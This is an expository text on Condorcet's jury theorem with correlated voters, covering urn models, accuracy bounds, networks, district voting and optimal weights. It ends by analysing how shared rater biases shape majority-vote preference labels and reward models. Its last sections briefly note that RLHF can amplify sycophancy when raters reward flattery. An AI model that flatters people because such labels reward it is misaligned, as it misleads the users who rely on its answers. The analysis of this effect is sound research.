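The same distribution can arise even when all the problems are equally difficult. *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors* (Berg, 1993) models voting as a series of draws from an urn, in which each voter's chance of being right depends on all the earlier votes. The standard version, the Pólya–Eggenberger urn, starts with $a$ balls marked "right" and $b$ marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes as it is marked, and returns it with another of the same kind.

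If the urn starts with two right balls and one wrong one, the first voter is right with probability $2/3$. The second is right with probability $3/4$ if the first was right and $1/2$ if not, which averages to $2/3$ again. Both are right with probability $2/3 \times 3/4 = 1/2$, so their correlation is $1/4$. The first three voters are all right with probability $2/3 \times 3/4 \times 4/5 = 0.4$. Each of the three orders in which exactly two are right has probability 0.1, so the majority is right with probability $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. The beta distribution with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ gives the same figures, and the two models agree at every group size.

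Voters in the Pólya–Eggenberger urn are interchangeable, so a voter's competence doesn't depend on her place in the queue, and the correlation between two votes doesn't fade with the distance between them. Kaniovski notes that both can happen in urn models generally. He also notes that the process can lock in on the wrong answer, which is true of this urn. An early mistake affects the accuracy limit however many people vote afterwards. If the first voter is right, the urn holds three right balls and one wrong, and the limit for those who follow is $7/8$. If the first voter is wrong, it holds two of each and the limit is one half.

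Berg (1996), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting*, used an urn model to study contagion. Berg concluded from a special case of the beta model that a very large group may still be fallible even when its members gain from acting together.

In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2025) derive the beta distribution in a third way, from a model in which voters may change their minds. Every voter is connected to every other. A fixed number $a$ of committed voters always back the right answer, and $b$ always back the wrong one. At each step, one of the $n$ uncommitted voters either keeps her opinion or copies another voter chosen at random. Over time, the number $k$ of uncommitted voters who are correct settles into a stable distribution. Braha and de Aguiar find it by setting the rate of moves from $k$ to $k+1$ equal to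 the rate of moves back. With two committed voters on the right side and one on the wrong side, the probability of each $k$ is proportional to $k+1$, as before. How often voters keep their opinions affects only how quickly the distribution settles.

Braha and de Aguiar prove that the limit in this model is always above $p$ when $a$ exceeds $b$. They add that the majority in a finite group does not always beat a single voter, but this is only because a tied vote counts as a failure. With two, four or six voters and $a = 2$, $b = 1$, for example, a strict majority is right less often than one voter. With any odd number of voters above one, the majority does better than a single voter, as the general theorem for interchangeable voters implies. If the numbers of committed voters on both sides grow in the same proportion, the correlation approaches zero and the limit approaches 1, as in Condorcet's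 theorem. Increasing the committed voters from seven against three to 14 against six raises the limit from 0.91 to 0.97.

In the urn, votes cause other votes, so they are not independent given the problem in Dietrich and Spiekermann's causal sense. The limit formula still works because de Finetti's theorem requires only symmetry, but $\alpha$ may not correspond to anything that existed before the voting began. Even a complete, ordered record of who was right would not show whether the votes came from the urn or from jurors whose shared evidence varies in quality according to the density $2\alpha$. Hiding earlier votes would make the urn's voters independent and raise their limit to one, but it would not help the jurors.

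### How far competence and correlation leave the limit open

In the beta family, $p$ and $\rho$ determine the limit. Without the beta assumption, they only restrict it to a wide range, and a short argument gives the endpoints.

Let $s(\alpha)$ be the accuracy of a very large group on a problem with competence $\alpha$. It is 0 when $\alpha$ is below one half, 1 when $\alpha$ is above one half, and one half when they are equal. The accuracy limit is the average, $E[s(\alpha)]$. If a quadratic function of $\alpha$ is at least $s(\alpha)$ everywhere between 0 and 1, its average is an upper bound on the limit. This bound can be calculated from $p$ and $\rho$, because the average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and variance of $\alpha$, which $p$ and $\rho$ determine. A quadratic that is at most $s(\alpha)$ everywhere between 0 and 1 gives a lower bound in the same way.

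The functions $\alpha + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and $\alpha - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ enclose the step. Above one half, the step exceeds $\alpha$ by $1-\alpha$, which is at most $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ because $2\alpha$ is at least 1. Below one half, it falls short of $\alpha$ by $\alpha$, which is at most $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ because $2(1-\alpha)$ is at least 1. The average of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is $p - p^2 - \operatorname{Var}(\alpha) = pq(1-\rho)$, so

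$$p - 2pq(1-\rho) \;\le\; P_\infty \;\le\; p + 2pq(1-\rho).$$

Highly correlated voters thus have a limit close to $p$, which makes sense because they nearly always vote as one.

When $\rho$ is below $(p-\tfrac12)/p$, the upper bound exceeds one and excludes nothing. Ladha's guarantee from 1992, whose proof also relies on a quadratic, then gives a better lower bound. For an endless group it is

$$P_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{(p-\frac12)^2}{(p-\frac12)^2 + \rho pq}.$$

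These bounds cannot be improved, because some groups come arbitrarily close to them. When correlation is weak, these groups have $\alpha$ equal to either $p + \rho pq/(p-\tfrac12)$ or a value close to one half, with probabilities that give mean $p$. The limit is close to the lower bound if the second value is just below one half, and equals one if it is just above. When the correlation exceeds $(p-\tfrac12)/p$, the higher value would be greater than 1, which is impossible for a competence. The extreme groups then have $\alpha$ equal to 0, 1 or a value close to one half, the last with probability $4pq(1-\rho)$. Moving that value from just below one half to just above it moves the limit from the bottom of the range to the top. Mixtures of these groups give every limit in between.

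For $p = 0.7$ the ranges are as follows, with the limits for the opinion-leader model and the beta distribution alongside:

| Correlation, $\rho$ | Lowest limit | Leader model | Beta | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.286 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

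As correlation increases, the lowest possible limit falls and then rises. Its minimum is $2p-1$, at a correlation of $(p-\tfrac12)/p$. This minimum is below one half only when $p$ is below 0.75, so only then can a large group do worse than a coin toss. *Bounds on the Competence of a Homogeneous Jury* (Zaigraev and Kaniovski, 2009) finds the same pattern for finite juries with interchangeable members. In large juries of modest competence, the lower bound may be below one half and the upper bound may be below one.

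These results don't require interchangeable voters, as long as the share of correct votes on each problem converges as voters are added, because the bounds use only the mean and variance of that share. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, study voters of any kind, with any pattern of dependence, and interleave two types of voter to show how loosely the mean and variance constrain the majority's accuracy. Suppose that slightly more than half the voters are always right, and that the others all copy one leader who is right 40% of the time. Average competence is about 0.7 and the variance of the share is about 0.06, which corresponds to $\rho = 0.286$. The majority is always right. If the infallible voters make up slightly less than half instead, the mean and variance barely change, but the majority is right only when the leader is, 40% of the time.

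Peleg and Zamir also prove that the limit can be one only if average competence is at least one half plus the limiting variance of the share. The ranges above give a tighter requirement, that the variance be at most $q(p-\tfrac12)$. Peleg and Zamir use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the limit is one if the standard deviation of the share becomes negligible compared with the margin by which average competence exceeds one half. The limit can therefore be one even if average competence falls towards one half as the group grows, provided the standard deviation shrinks faster than that margin.

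The full range may be wider than anything that happens in practice, since the groups at its ends have a competence that sits just on one side of one half for a large fraction of problems. Smoother assumptions agree much better with one another. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, considers voters who are right when a hidden score falls below a cutoff. The score is a weighted sum of a random factor that all voters share and one that is private to each, both normally distributed. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between two voters' scores, the accuracy limit is

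$$P_\infty = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Aksu writes $\gamma$ for the correlation between votes as well, but the two differ. At $p = 0.7$, a correlation of 0.2 between scores produces one of only 0.12 between votes. After conversion, the model's limits at vote correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.75, the same to two decimal places as those of the beta distribution.

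The agreement between the two smooth models is some reassurance to anyone who knows only $p$ and $\rho$ and believes that competence varies smoothly, but it does not show that competence actually varies this way. In the leader model, competence takes only two values, and at $\rho = 0.2$ the limit is 0.12 lower than in either smooth model. Dietrich and Spiekermann's economists, with $p = 0.74$ and $\rho = 0.325$, are a worse case. Their limit is 0.5, close to the lowest possible for those values, 0.48.

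How often $\alpha$ falls below one half determines the limit, and small groups provide very little information about that. For example, two groups can both have $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.1$, so that neither ever has more than ten effective voters. In one, $\alpha$ could be 0.51 on 37% of problems and 0.81 on the rest, while in the other it could be 0.49 on 32% of problems and 0.80 on the rest.

| Number of voters, $n$ | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | No limit |
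|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ is 0.51 or 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1 |
| $\alpha$ is 0.49 or 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Eleven voters from one group do as well as eleven from the other, and their voting records would look almost the same. It takes about 10,000 votes to tell with reasonable confidence whether competence on a single problem is 0.49 or 0.51.

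## When a large majority can still be trusted, and whether another voting rule helps

If voters' errors become uncorrelated, on average, as the group grows, we can trust a large group's decision without knowing how often problems are misleading. Pivato proved that the decision is then almost certain to be correct under any rule that depends only on the average of the votes, with each vote coded as a number. These rules include plurality voting, points systems for ranking several options, and averaging numerical estimates.

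For a yes-or-no question, the theorem has two main conditions. Every voter must be right more often than wrong, by at least some fixed margin, whichever answer is true, and the average covariance between two voters' errors must tend to zero as the number of voters grows. The average vote then approaches its expected value, which is on the correct side.

Pivato measures covariance with the true answer held fixed. The jury that recognises guilt more easily than innocence has a pairwise correlation of 0.12 across all trials, but none among trials of guilty defendants or among trials of innocent ones, so it meets the condition. The jury with the shared testimony fails the condition because the testimony is sometimes misleading, which keeps the covariance at 0.0225 at any jury size, even among trials of guilty defendants.

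In a real population, the condition fails if one influence affects a constant share of voters, however large the electorate. Suppose a tenth of the electorate reads the same newspaper, readers' votes have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, and nobody else's votes are correlated. One pair of voters in a hundred consists of two readers, so the average correlation tends to 0.003 as the electorate grows, and the effective number of voters never exceeds 333.

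The majority can still be reliable when the condition fails. If the 10% of voters who read the paper copy it every time, and everyone else is independently right with probability 0.7, then about 63% of a large electorate is still right when the paper is wrong. The probability of a correct majority therefore approaches one as the electorate grows. The paper's mistakes decide the vote only if its readers make up more than 28.6% of the electorate. The threshold is the same in the opinion-leader model, where every voter copies some of the time.

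### Blocks that always agree

Pivato worries that concentrated media ownership leaves most voters with very few independent sources. In an extreme case, an electorate consists of five equal blocks, and each block follows its own newspaper on every question. Each newspaper is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three newspapers are right. The probability of this is 0.837, whether a block has a thousand members or a million.

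The effective number of voters is exactly five. Accuracy improves only with more blocks, rising to 0.922 with eleven and above 0.999 with 101.

Unequal blocks do worse. If one newspaper has 40% of the electorate and four others have 15% each, the large block wins whenever at least one small block agrees with it. The majority is right with probability

$$0.7\,(1-0.3^4) + 0.3 \times 0.7^4 = 0.766,$$

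which is lower than three independent voters would achieve. If one block has more than half the electorate, the other blocks make no difference and accuracy is 0.7.

### Networks that keep correlation local

Most social influence is less uniform than this, because people are influenced by those they know, who differ from one voter to the next. Pivato first considers the case in which each voter's errors are correlated only with those of direct contacts. The average covariance then vanishes if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. This condition can hold even if a few people have enormous numbers of contacts, as long as the average stays modest, as it does in many networks that resemble real ones. But if every pair of people has the same fixed chance of knowing each other, the average number of contacts grows in proportion to the population and the condition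 fails.

When influence travels further, to friends of friends and beyond, it has to fade with distance faster than the number of people at that distance grows. On a square grid, a voter has $4r$ others $r$ steps away, so it is enough for the correlation to shrink by any constant factor with each step. In a branching network where everyone has three contacts, the number of people doubles with each step, so the correlation has to fall by more than half each time.

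In simulations by Braha and de Aguiar, where correlation can spread beyond direct contacts, a ring did better than a random network and a network with hubs did worse. The ring keeps an advantage when 1% of its links are rewired to random voters, but the advantage shrinks as more links are rewired. Hubs act as secondary opinion leaders because others consult them so often. Pivato's favourable result for networks with hubs is consistent with this because it assumes that correlation stops at direct contacts, whereas in the simulations an opinion copied from a hub can be copied again.

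Braha and de Aguiar also prove a result that shows why vanishing correlation is not enough on its own. Take an electorate in which everyone can consult everyone else, with five committed leaders who are right and two who are wrong. Voters adopt the opinion they encounter nine times out of ten and the opposite one the rest of the time. Their formulas give:

| Number of voters, $n$ | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | No limit |
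|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, $p$ | 0.633 | 0.544 | 0.506 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise correlation, $\rho$ | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Effective number of voters | 6 | 26 | 206 | no limit |

The majority's accuracy tends to one half even though the effective number of voters grows without bound. In a larger electorate, each voter hears from the seven leaders less often and from other voters more often, and every reversal distorts what the leaders said. Competence therefore falls towards one half faster than the spread of the vote share shrinks. Pivato's condition excludes this case because it requires competence to stay above one half by a fixed margin. If the same voters consulted only the leaders, each would be right 67% of the time, independently, and the majority's accuracy would tend to one.

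Hubs are harmless if they bring in new information. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, by Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, extends a model by Vincent Conitzer in which every pair of contacts has one conversation. Each conversation independently favours the right answer more often than the wrong one, and voters go with the majority of their own conversations. If one person talks to everybody and the others talk only to that person, each of the others has had a different conversation, so their votes are independent.

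In Procaccia and colleagues' version, voters rank several options. Rules that follow the majority on each pair of options provably recover the true ranking in a large electorate, whatever the network, provided that no voter gives too much weight to a single conversation. This holds because voters with few contacts are correlated with few others, and voters with many contacts have heard enough conversations to be nearly always right. Choosing the ranking submitted most often also works if all conversations are equally reliable, but can fail if they are not.

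Pivato also shows that if the covariance vanishes before discussion, it still vanishes after voters replace their opinions with weighted averages of their own and other people's, provided no voter's total influence on the rest exceeds a fixed bound. The result applies to opinions that can be averaged, such as estimates or degrees of confidence, not to yes-or-no votes. Pivato cautions that all his network results treat the network as given, but people seek out contacts who already agree with them, which can produce echo chambers.

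### Voting in districts first

When voters' errors are correlated within known groups, one remedy is to let each group vote separately and then take a majority of the groups' decisions, as an electoral college does. According to Pivato, Guillermo Owen argued in 1986 that this indirect majority can be more reliable than a direct one in such cases. Boland and colleagues modelled dependence between voters in both systems. With the unequal newspaper blocks above, giving each block one vote raises accuracy from 0.766 to 0.837.

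With equal groups the answer is less obvious. Take nine voters in three districts of three, with the districts independent of one another, and let $d_k$ be the probability that exactly $k$ members of a district are right. The two methods disagree only if one district is unanimous and the other two have each voted two to one the other way. If the unanimous district is right, five of the nine voters are right and a direct vote succeeds where the indirect vote fails. If it is wrong, the reverse happens. Counting the three choices of unanimous district,

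$$P_{\text{direct}} - P_{\text{indirect}} = 3\left(d_3 d_1^2 - d_0 d_2^2\right).$$

Voting by district is therefore better if $d_3/d_0$, the odds that a unanimous district is right, is less than $(d_2/d_1)^2$, the combined odds for two districts that each split two to one.

Independent voters never meet this condition if they are better than chance. At $p = 0.7$, a direct vote is right with probability 0.901 and the district vote with probability 0.880. Positive correlation does not settle the matter either way:

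| Voters within each district | $p$ | $\rho$ | Direct | By district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.70 | 0 | 0.901 | 0.880 |
| Competence follows the beta distribution with $a=2$, $b=1$ | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.805 | 0.784 |
| A false rumour misleads the whole district one time in ten | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.759 | 0.791 |

In the last row, voters who have not heard the rumour are independently right with probability 0.7. Unanimity in that row is often a sign of the rumour, and the district vote limits the rumour's effect to one vote in three. In the beta row, unanimity is usually a sign that the problem is easy, and the district vote discards that information. Whether Owen's suggestion helps depends on why the members of a group agree.

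*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives a case in which disagreement within districts has the same effect. One unidentified voter in each district is always wrong, and the other two are each right with probability 0.9, so average competence is 0.6. A direct vote of all nine voters is right with probability 0.886, and a majority of the district decisions is right with probability 0.905. Unanimous districts are always wrong in this example, so reversing their decisions before taking the majority of districts raises the probability to 0.914.

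### Weights and quotas

Voters who differ in competence should not have equal weight. If voters are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, Shapley and Grofman show that the best rule gives voter $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

An independent vote from a voter who is right with probability $p_i$ multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, so a weighted majority can combine the votes by giving each one a weight of $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$. Suppose two voters are right with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.6. One of the better voters deciding alone is right with probability 0.900, an unweighted majority with probability 0.877, and the weighted majority with probability 0.927. The weighted rule follows the two better voters when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't.

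These weights depend only on each voter's own competence, so they are no longer right when votes are correlated. Two voters who always agree provide only as much evidence as one, however competent they are. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs that are roughly independent of each other, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting the bloc as if it were a single voter. They say this comes very close to the best possible result if correlations between blocs are small, but they do not prove it. With the newspaper blocks, this method gives each newspaper one vote of equal weight. A record of votes can reveal such blocs even if nobody knows the right answers, because members of a bloc agree with each other more often than with other voters.

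Another option is to change the quota, the number of votes needed for a decision. *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2009) shows that there is a quota at which correlation has no effect on the probability of a correct verdict. Positive correlation lowers that probability when the quota is smaller than this and raises it when the quota is larger.

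The quota is easy to find in Bahadur's distribution with the higher correlations set to zero, which Kaniovski uses for simple majorities. Suppose a correct verdict needs at least $k$ correct votes. Adding up the patterns that qualify, the effect of correlation is proportional to $\rho\,[b(k-2) - b(k-1)]$, where $b(j)$ is the probability that exactly $j$ of $n-2$ independent voters are right. The two terms cancel when

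$$k = 1 + (n-1)p.$$

For eleven voters with $p = 0.7$, the robust quota is eight votes. The jury then reaches a correct verdict with probability 0.570 whatever the correlation, which is worse than a single juror's 0.7. A simple majority gives 0.922 with independent voters and 0.695 at the strongest correlation this distribution allows. Kaniovski and Zaigraev acknowledge that the robust quota can do worse than simple majority. The robust quota's accuracy falls toward one half as the group grows, because it requires about as many correct votes as the group casts on average.

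### The best rule for a given split

If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem implies that the best rule using only the number of votes on each side is to choose the answer under which the observed split is more probable.

Sometimes a jury is more accurate if it requires more than a simple majority to convict. Suppose each of eleven jurors is right with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.6 if the defendant is innocent. A vote of seven to four for conviction is then more than four times as likely if the defendant is innocent than if guilty, while a vote of eight to three is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, requiring eight votes to convict instead of six raises the jury's accuracy from 88% to 98%.

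Now suppose that competence has the same distribution whichever answer is true. Let $u_k$ be the probability that exactly $k$ of $n$ interchangeable voters are right. If $k$ of them choose an answer, it is correct with probability

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k + u_{n-k}}.$$

Following the majority is therefore the best rule exactly when $u_k \ge u_{n-k}$ for every $k > n/2$. Shapley and Grofman prove this result for voters with any symmetric pattern of dependence.

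If the voters come from an endless supply, the condition can be put in terms of competence. With the sum running over competence levels above one half,

$$u_k - u_{n-k} = \binom{n}{k}\sum_{x>1/2}\left[\Pr(x)-\Pr(1-x)\right]\left[x^k(1-x)^{n-k} - x^{n-k}(1-x)^k\right].$$

The second bracket is positive whenever $k$ exceeds $n/2$. Under tendency to competence, the first bracket is never negative, so no rule based on the split can beat the majority at any group size. The converse needs a large group, in which a majority share $x$ arises either from a problem with competence $x$, where the majority is right, or from one with competence $1-x$, where it is wrong. If problems with competence $1-x$ are more common, the group does better to choose the minority's answer whenever it sees that split. Majority rule is therefore the best rule at every group size exactly when tendency to competence holds.

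Dietrich and Spiekermann's economists fail this condition. Each has a 0.99 chance of being right on half their problems and a 0.49 chance on the rest. A panel of three should follow its majority, but a panel of five should reverse a three-to-two vote, and a panel of eleven should reverse every majority up to nine to two. Panels hardly ever split this much on an easy problem, so the problem is probably a hard one, on which each economist is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

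| Number of economists, $n$ | 3 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.742 | 0.736 | 0.710 | 0.632 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| Best rule for the split | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.790 | 0.868 | 0.989 | 1 |

The extra accuracy comes from the misleading problems, where the panel's slight tendency to err becomes evidence for the other answer.

The best rule's limit is the majority's limit with $\Pr(x)$ replaced by the larger of $\Pr(x)$ and $\Pr(1-x)$ for each $x$ above one half. For the profession whose competence is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1 on 60%, 10%, 25% and 5% of problems, reversing majorities of about 60% raises the limit from 0.70 to 0.85. It cannot go higher, because problems with competence 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same split. For a group that satisfies tendency to competence, no rule of this kind can exceed the majority's limit, even if that limit is as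 low as 65%.

### Knowing when to overrule the majority

Reversing narrow majorities helps the economists when their competence on the harder problems is 0.49, but it would hurt them if their competence were 0.51. A very large panel that followed its majority would then almost always be right, while one that reversed its narrow majorities would be right only about half the time. Choosing between the rules therefore requires knowing whether the panel's competence on the harder problems is above or below one half.

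Voting records alone, however long, cannot show whether voters are more often right than wrong. Suppose the two answers are equally likely to be true and competence does not depend on which one is. If $u_k$ is the probability that exactly $k$ of $n$ votes are correct, the probability that $k$ votes favour a given answer is $\tfrac12(u_k + u_{n-k})$. This sum stays the same if the probabilities of competence $x$ and $1-x$ are exchanged. A panel of economists with competence 0.49 therefore produces the same patterns of votes, with the same probabilities, as one with competence 0.51. The panels differ only in how often their votes are correct.

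Shapley and Grofman mention a finding by Grofman, Owen and Scott Feld that the log-odds weights can be approximated, under assumptions they call "not unreasonable", from how often each voter agrees with the majority. This method can fail when voters' errors have a shared cause. Suppose a very large jury hears testimony that misleads it in one trial out of five. A juror who is never wrong agrees with the majority in 80% of trials. A juror who sides with the testimony 95% of the time is right in only 77% of trials but agrees with the majority in 95%. The second juror therefore gets about twice the weight of the first.

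A group can avoid the circularity by finding out the right answers to a sample of past questions by other means. It can then sort the questions by how closely the vote split and count how often the majority was right in each category. The sample size is the number of questions, and polling more voters on the same ones does not make up for having too few questions. If narrow majorities are right 40% of the time, it takes about 100 closely split questions to distinguish this from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. A very large panel of the economists would need far fewer, because its narrow majorities are always wrong, and ten wrong out of ten would happen by chance only once in 1,024 samples.

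The outside evidence must be free of the influences that misled the voters. Another economist who had read the same bank accounts in 2007 would have repeated the panel's mistake, while the recession revealed it. The sample must also resemble the questions on which the group will use the rule. Questions whose answers become known quickly may be easier than the rest, so a group that checked only those could wrongly conclude that its narrow majorities are also reliable on harder questions.

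## Adding raters to majority-vote preference labels

A group can learn when to distrust its majority only by checking some of its answers another way. People who collect preference labels can seldom do this, and asking more raters about each comparison seems like the natural way to make the labels more accurate.

### What raters have in common

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem applies to preference labels with little adjustment. The raters are the voters, and a problem is a comparison of two answers together with everything that influences more than one of its raters. Suppose for now that one answer is better. Problem-specific competence is then the share of the rater population that would pick the better answer. As raters are added, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches the share of comparisons on which most of the population would pick the better answer, plus half the share on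 which the population splits evenly.

Common causes of raters' errors are easy to find, and written instructions are the most obvious. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Despite this geographic diversity, the raters came through only two vendors and worked from largely the same guidelines. One vendor's raters mostly gave firm judgements, while the other's hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train people differently, perhaps unintentionally, though the raters who hedged more may also have had easier requests to judge.

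Shared working conditions may also correlate raters' errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. The preferences of raters with the same vendor, schedule and exposure to distressing material would then shift in the same direction. This is a hypothesis, and the public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference labelling.

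Some developers introduce a common cause on purpose. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, the developers' latest reward models rank the candidate answers, and raters start from that ranking. This saves time, but if the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, everyone who labels that pair starts from the same mistake.

Raters can also share shortcuts that nobody taught them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes two in its table of common errors in preference data, which are that longer answers look more helpful and that raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they cared about seven qualities such as factuality and safety. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned,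 predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures designed to capture the seven qualities. This is an association, and long answers may sometimes deserve their ratings because they contain more.

### A shortcut that misleads on one comparison in five

Suppose that on 80% of comparisons a rater picks the better answer with probability 0.8. On the other 20% the worse answer is the longer and more confident one, and the shortcut cuts the probability to 0.4. Average competence is

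$$p = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72.$$

The variance of competence across comparisons is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.0256$. Dividing this by $pq = 0.2016$ gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.13.

| Raters per comparison, $n$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 101 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons (0.8) | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 | 0.999 | >0.999 | 1 |
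| Misleading comparisons (0.4) | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.174 | 0.021 | 0 |
| All comparisons | 0.720 | 0.787 | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.80 |
| Independent raters, $p = 0.72$ | 0.720 | 0.809 | 0.862 | 0.942 | 0.984 | >0.999 | 1 |
| All comparisons, if 0.4 becomes 0.55 | 0.750 | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.969 | 1 |

Someone who measured a competence of 0.72 and applied Condorcet's formula would expect 101 raters to be almost infallible. They do worse than five.

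Accuracy peaks at 0.840 with 13 raters and then declines towards 0.80. When the number of raters rises from one to three, the gain on ordinary comparisons is eight times the loss on misleading ones. Each further pair of raters cuts that ratio by a third, so the loss exceeds the gain when the number rises from 13 to 15. Tendency to competence fails here because raters have a competence of 0.4 on a fifth of comparisons and 0.6 on none.

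Suppose the shortcut is a little weaker, so that raters are right with probability 0.55 on the difficult comparisons. Average competence rises by only 0.03, to 0.75, but the limit of the majority's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 1, because raters are now more likely to be right than wrong on every comparison.

Even when the majority's accuracy tends to one as raters are added, it can do so slowly. With 101 raters it is 0.969, and it rises more slowly when competence is closer to one half. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions on which AI advisers are right 70% of the time on average. If competence is 0.7 on every question, the majority of 14 independent advisers is right 94% of the time. If competence is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the rest, their figures imply about 76%, even though competence is above one half on every question.

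### How many raters developers use

Current practice uses few raters per comparison, which corresponds to the left-hand end of the table. Wang and colleagues required three to five. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three, at two to five dollars a comparison. *Cheems* (2025), which describes a Chinese benchmark for reward models, uses two raters who work separately. *ResponseRank* imitated typical data collection by drawing one label at random from the four available for each comparison.

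Correlation lowers label accuracy only slightly in groups this small. In the example, the majority vote of three correlated raters is right on 78.7% of comparisons, compared with 80.9% for three independent raters. This doesn't mean that the effect is also small in larger groups.

Under the handbook's rule, developers discard any pair on which fewer than 70% of raters agree. With three raters, only unanimous pairs survive, because two out of three is 67%. In the example, this keeps 47% of the comparisons and raises label accuracy from 78.7% to 89.5%. Unanimous labels from three independent raters with the same competence would be right 94.4% of the time, so the error rate in the example is nearly twice what independence would suggest.

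If two checks in a row confirm a label that favours the longer answer, the label may be right, or both checks may share a bias towards length. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels in sequence, tracks both explanations and, when they remain similarly plausible, chooses a different kind of check instead of repeating the old one. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 voters who were each right 70% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores behind the votes made a unanimous wrong answer about 10,000 times as common as among independent voters.

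Wang and colleagues keep only the three labels that agree best, and exclude the comparison if even those are far apart. If two of five raters spot a false claim that the other three miss, this procedure removes those two raters' labels. The raters in *Cheems* resolve disagreements through discussion, following the written rules rather than their own judgement. This may well correct careless mistakes, but it would not correct a fault in the rules.

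### What a reward model learns

In its usual form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, a reward model gives each answer a score, and its estimate of the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference $\Delta$ between their scores:

$$\Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If a share $s$ of the population prefers the first answer, the best fit to a large number of labels sets this probability equal to $s$, so

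$$\Delta = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The first answer gets the higher score exactly when more than half the population prefers it. A reward model trained on enough labels therefore ranks a pair of answers as a very large majority vote would, even if each label came from a single rater, because it pools votes from many similar comparisons. Adding comparisons moves the model toward the same limit as adding raters.

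Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this case of unlimited data in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When the population's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form, the fitted scores reproduce them exactly, whether the raters reward truth or flattery.

Using majority labels instead of single ones changes the size of the score differences but not their direction. For the 0.8/0.4 example, with unlimited comparisons:

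| Labels used for training | Lead of the better answer, ordinary comparisons | Lead of the better answer, misleading comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Majority of three | 2.15 | −0.61 |
| Majority of 11 | 4.44 | −1.12 |
| Three raters, unanimous pairs only | 4.16 | −1.22 |

Keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree triples each lead in log-odds, because a population that splits $s$ to $1-s$ produces unanimous votes in the ratio $s^3$ to $(1-s)^3$. The labels become much more accurate, but the reward model still ranks every pair the same way.

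The size of a lead matters when developers next train the language model to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard formula for the ideal result, in which a lead of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of producing one answer rather than another by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, training on single labels multiplies the odds of the worse answer on a misleading comparison by 1.5, and training on unanimous labels multiplies them by 3.4. Tripling $\lambda$ for the unanimous labels brings the 3.4 back down to 1.5. So with unlimited comparisons, the more expensive labels have no effect that changing $\lambda$ would not also have.

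### Errors in one comparison and errors in many

So far we have assumed that the reward model has a separate score difference for each kind of comparison. Real reward models generalise from one kind to another, and whether that helps depends on what caused the raters' mistakes.

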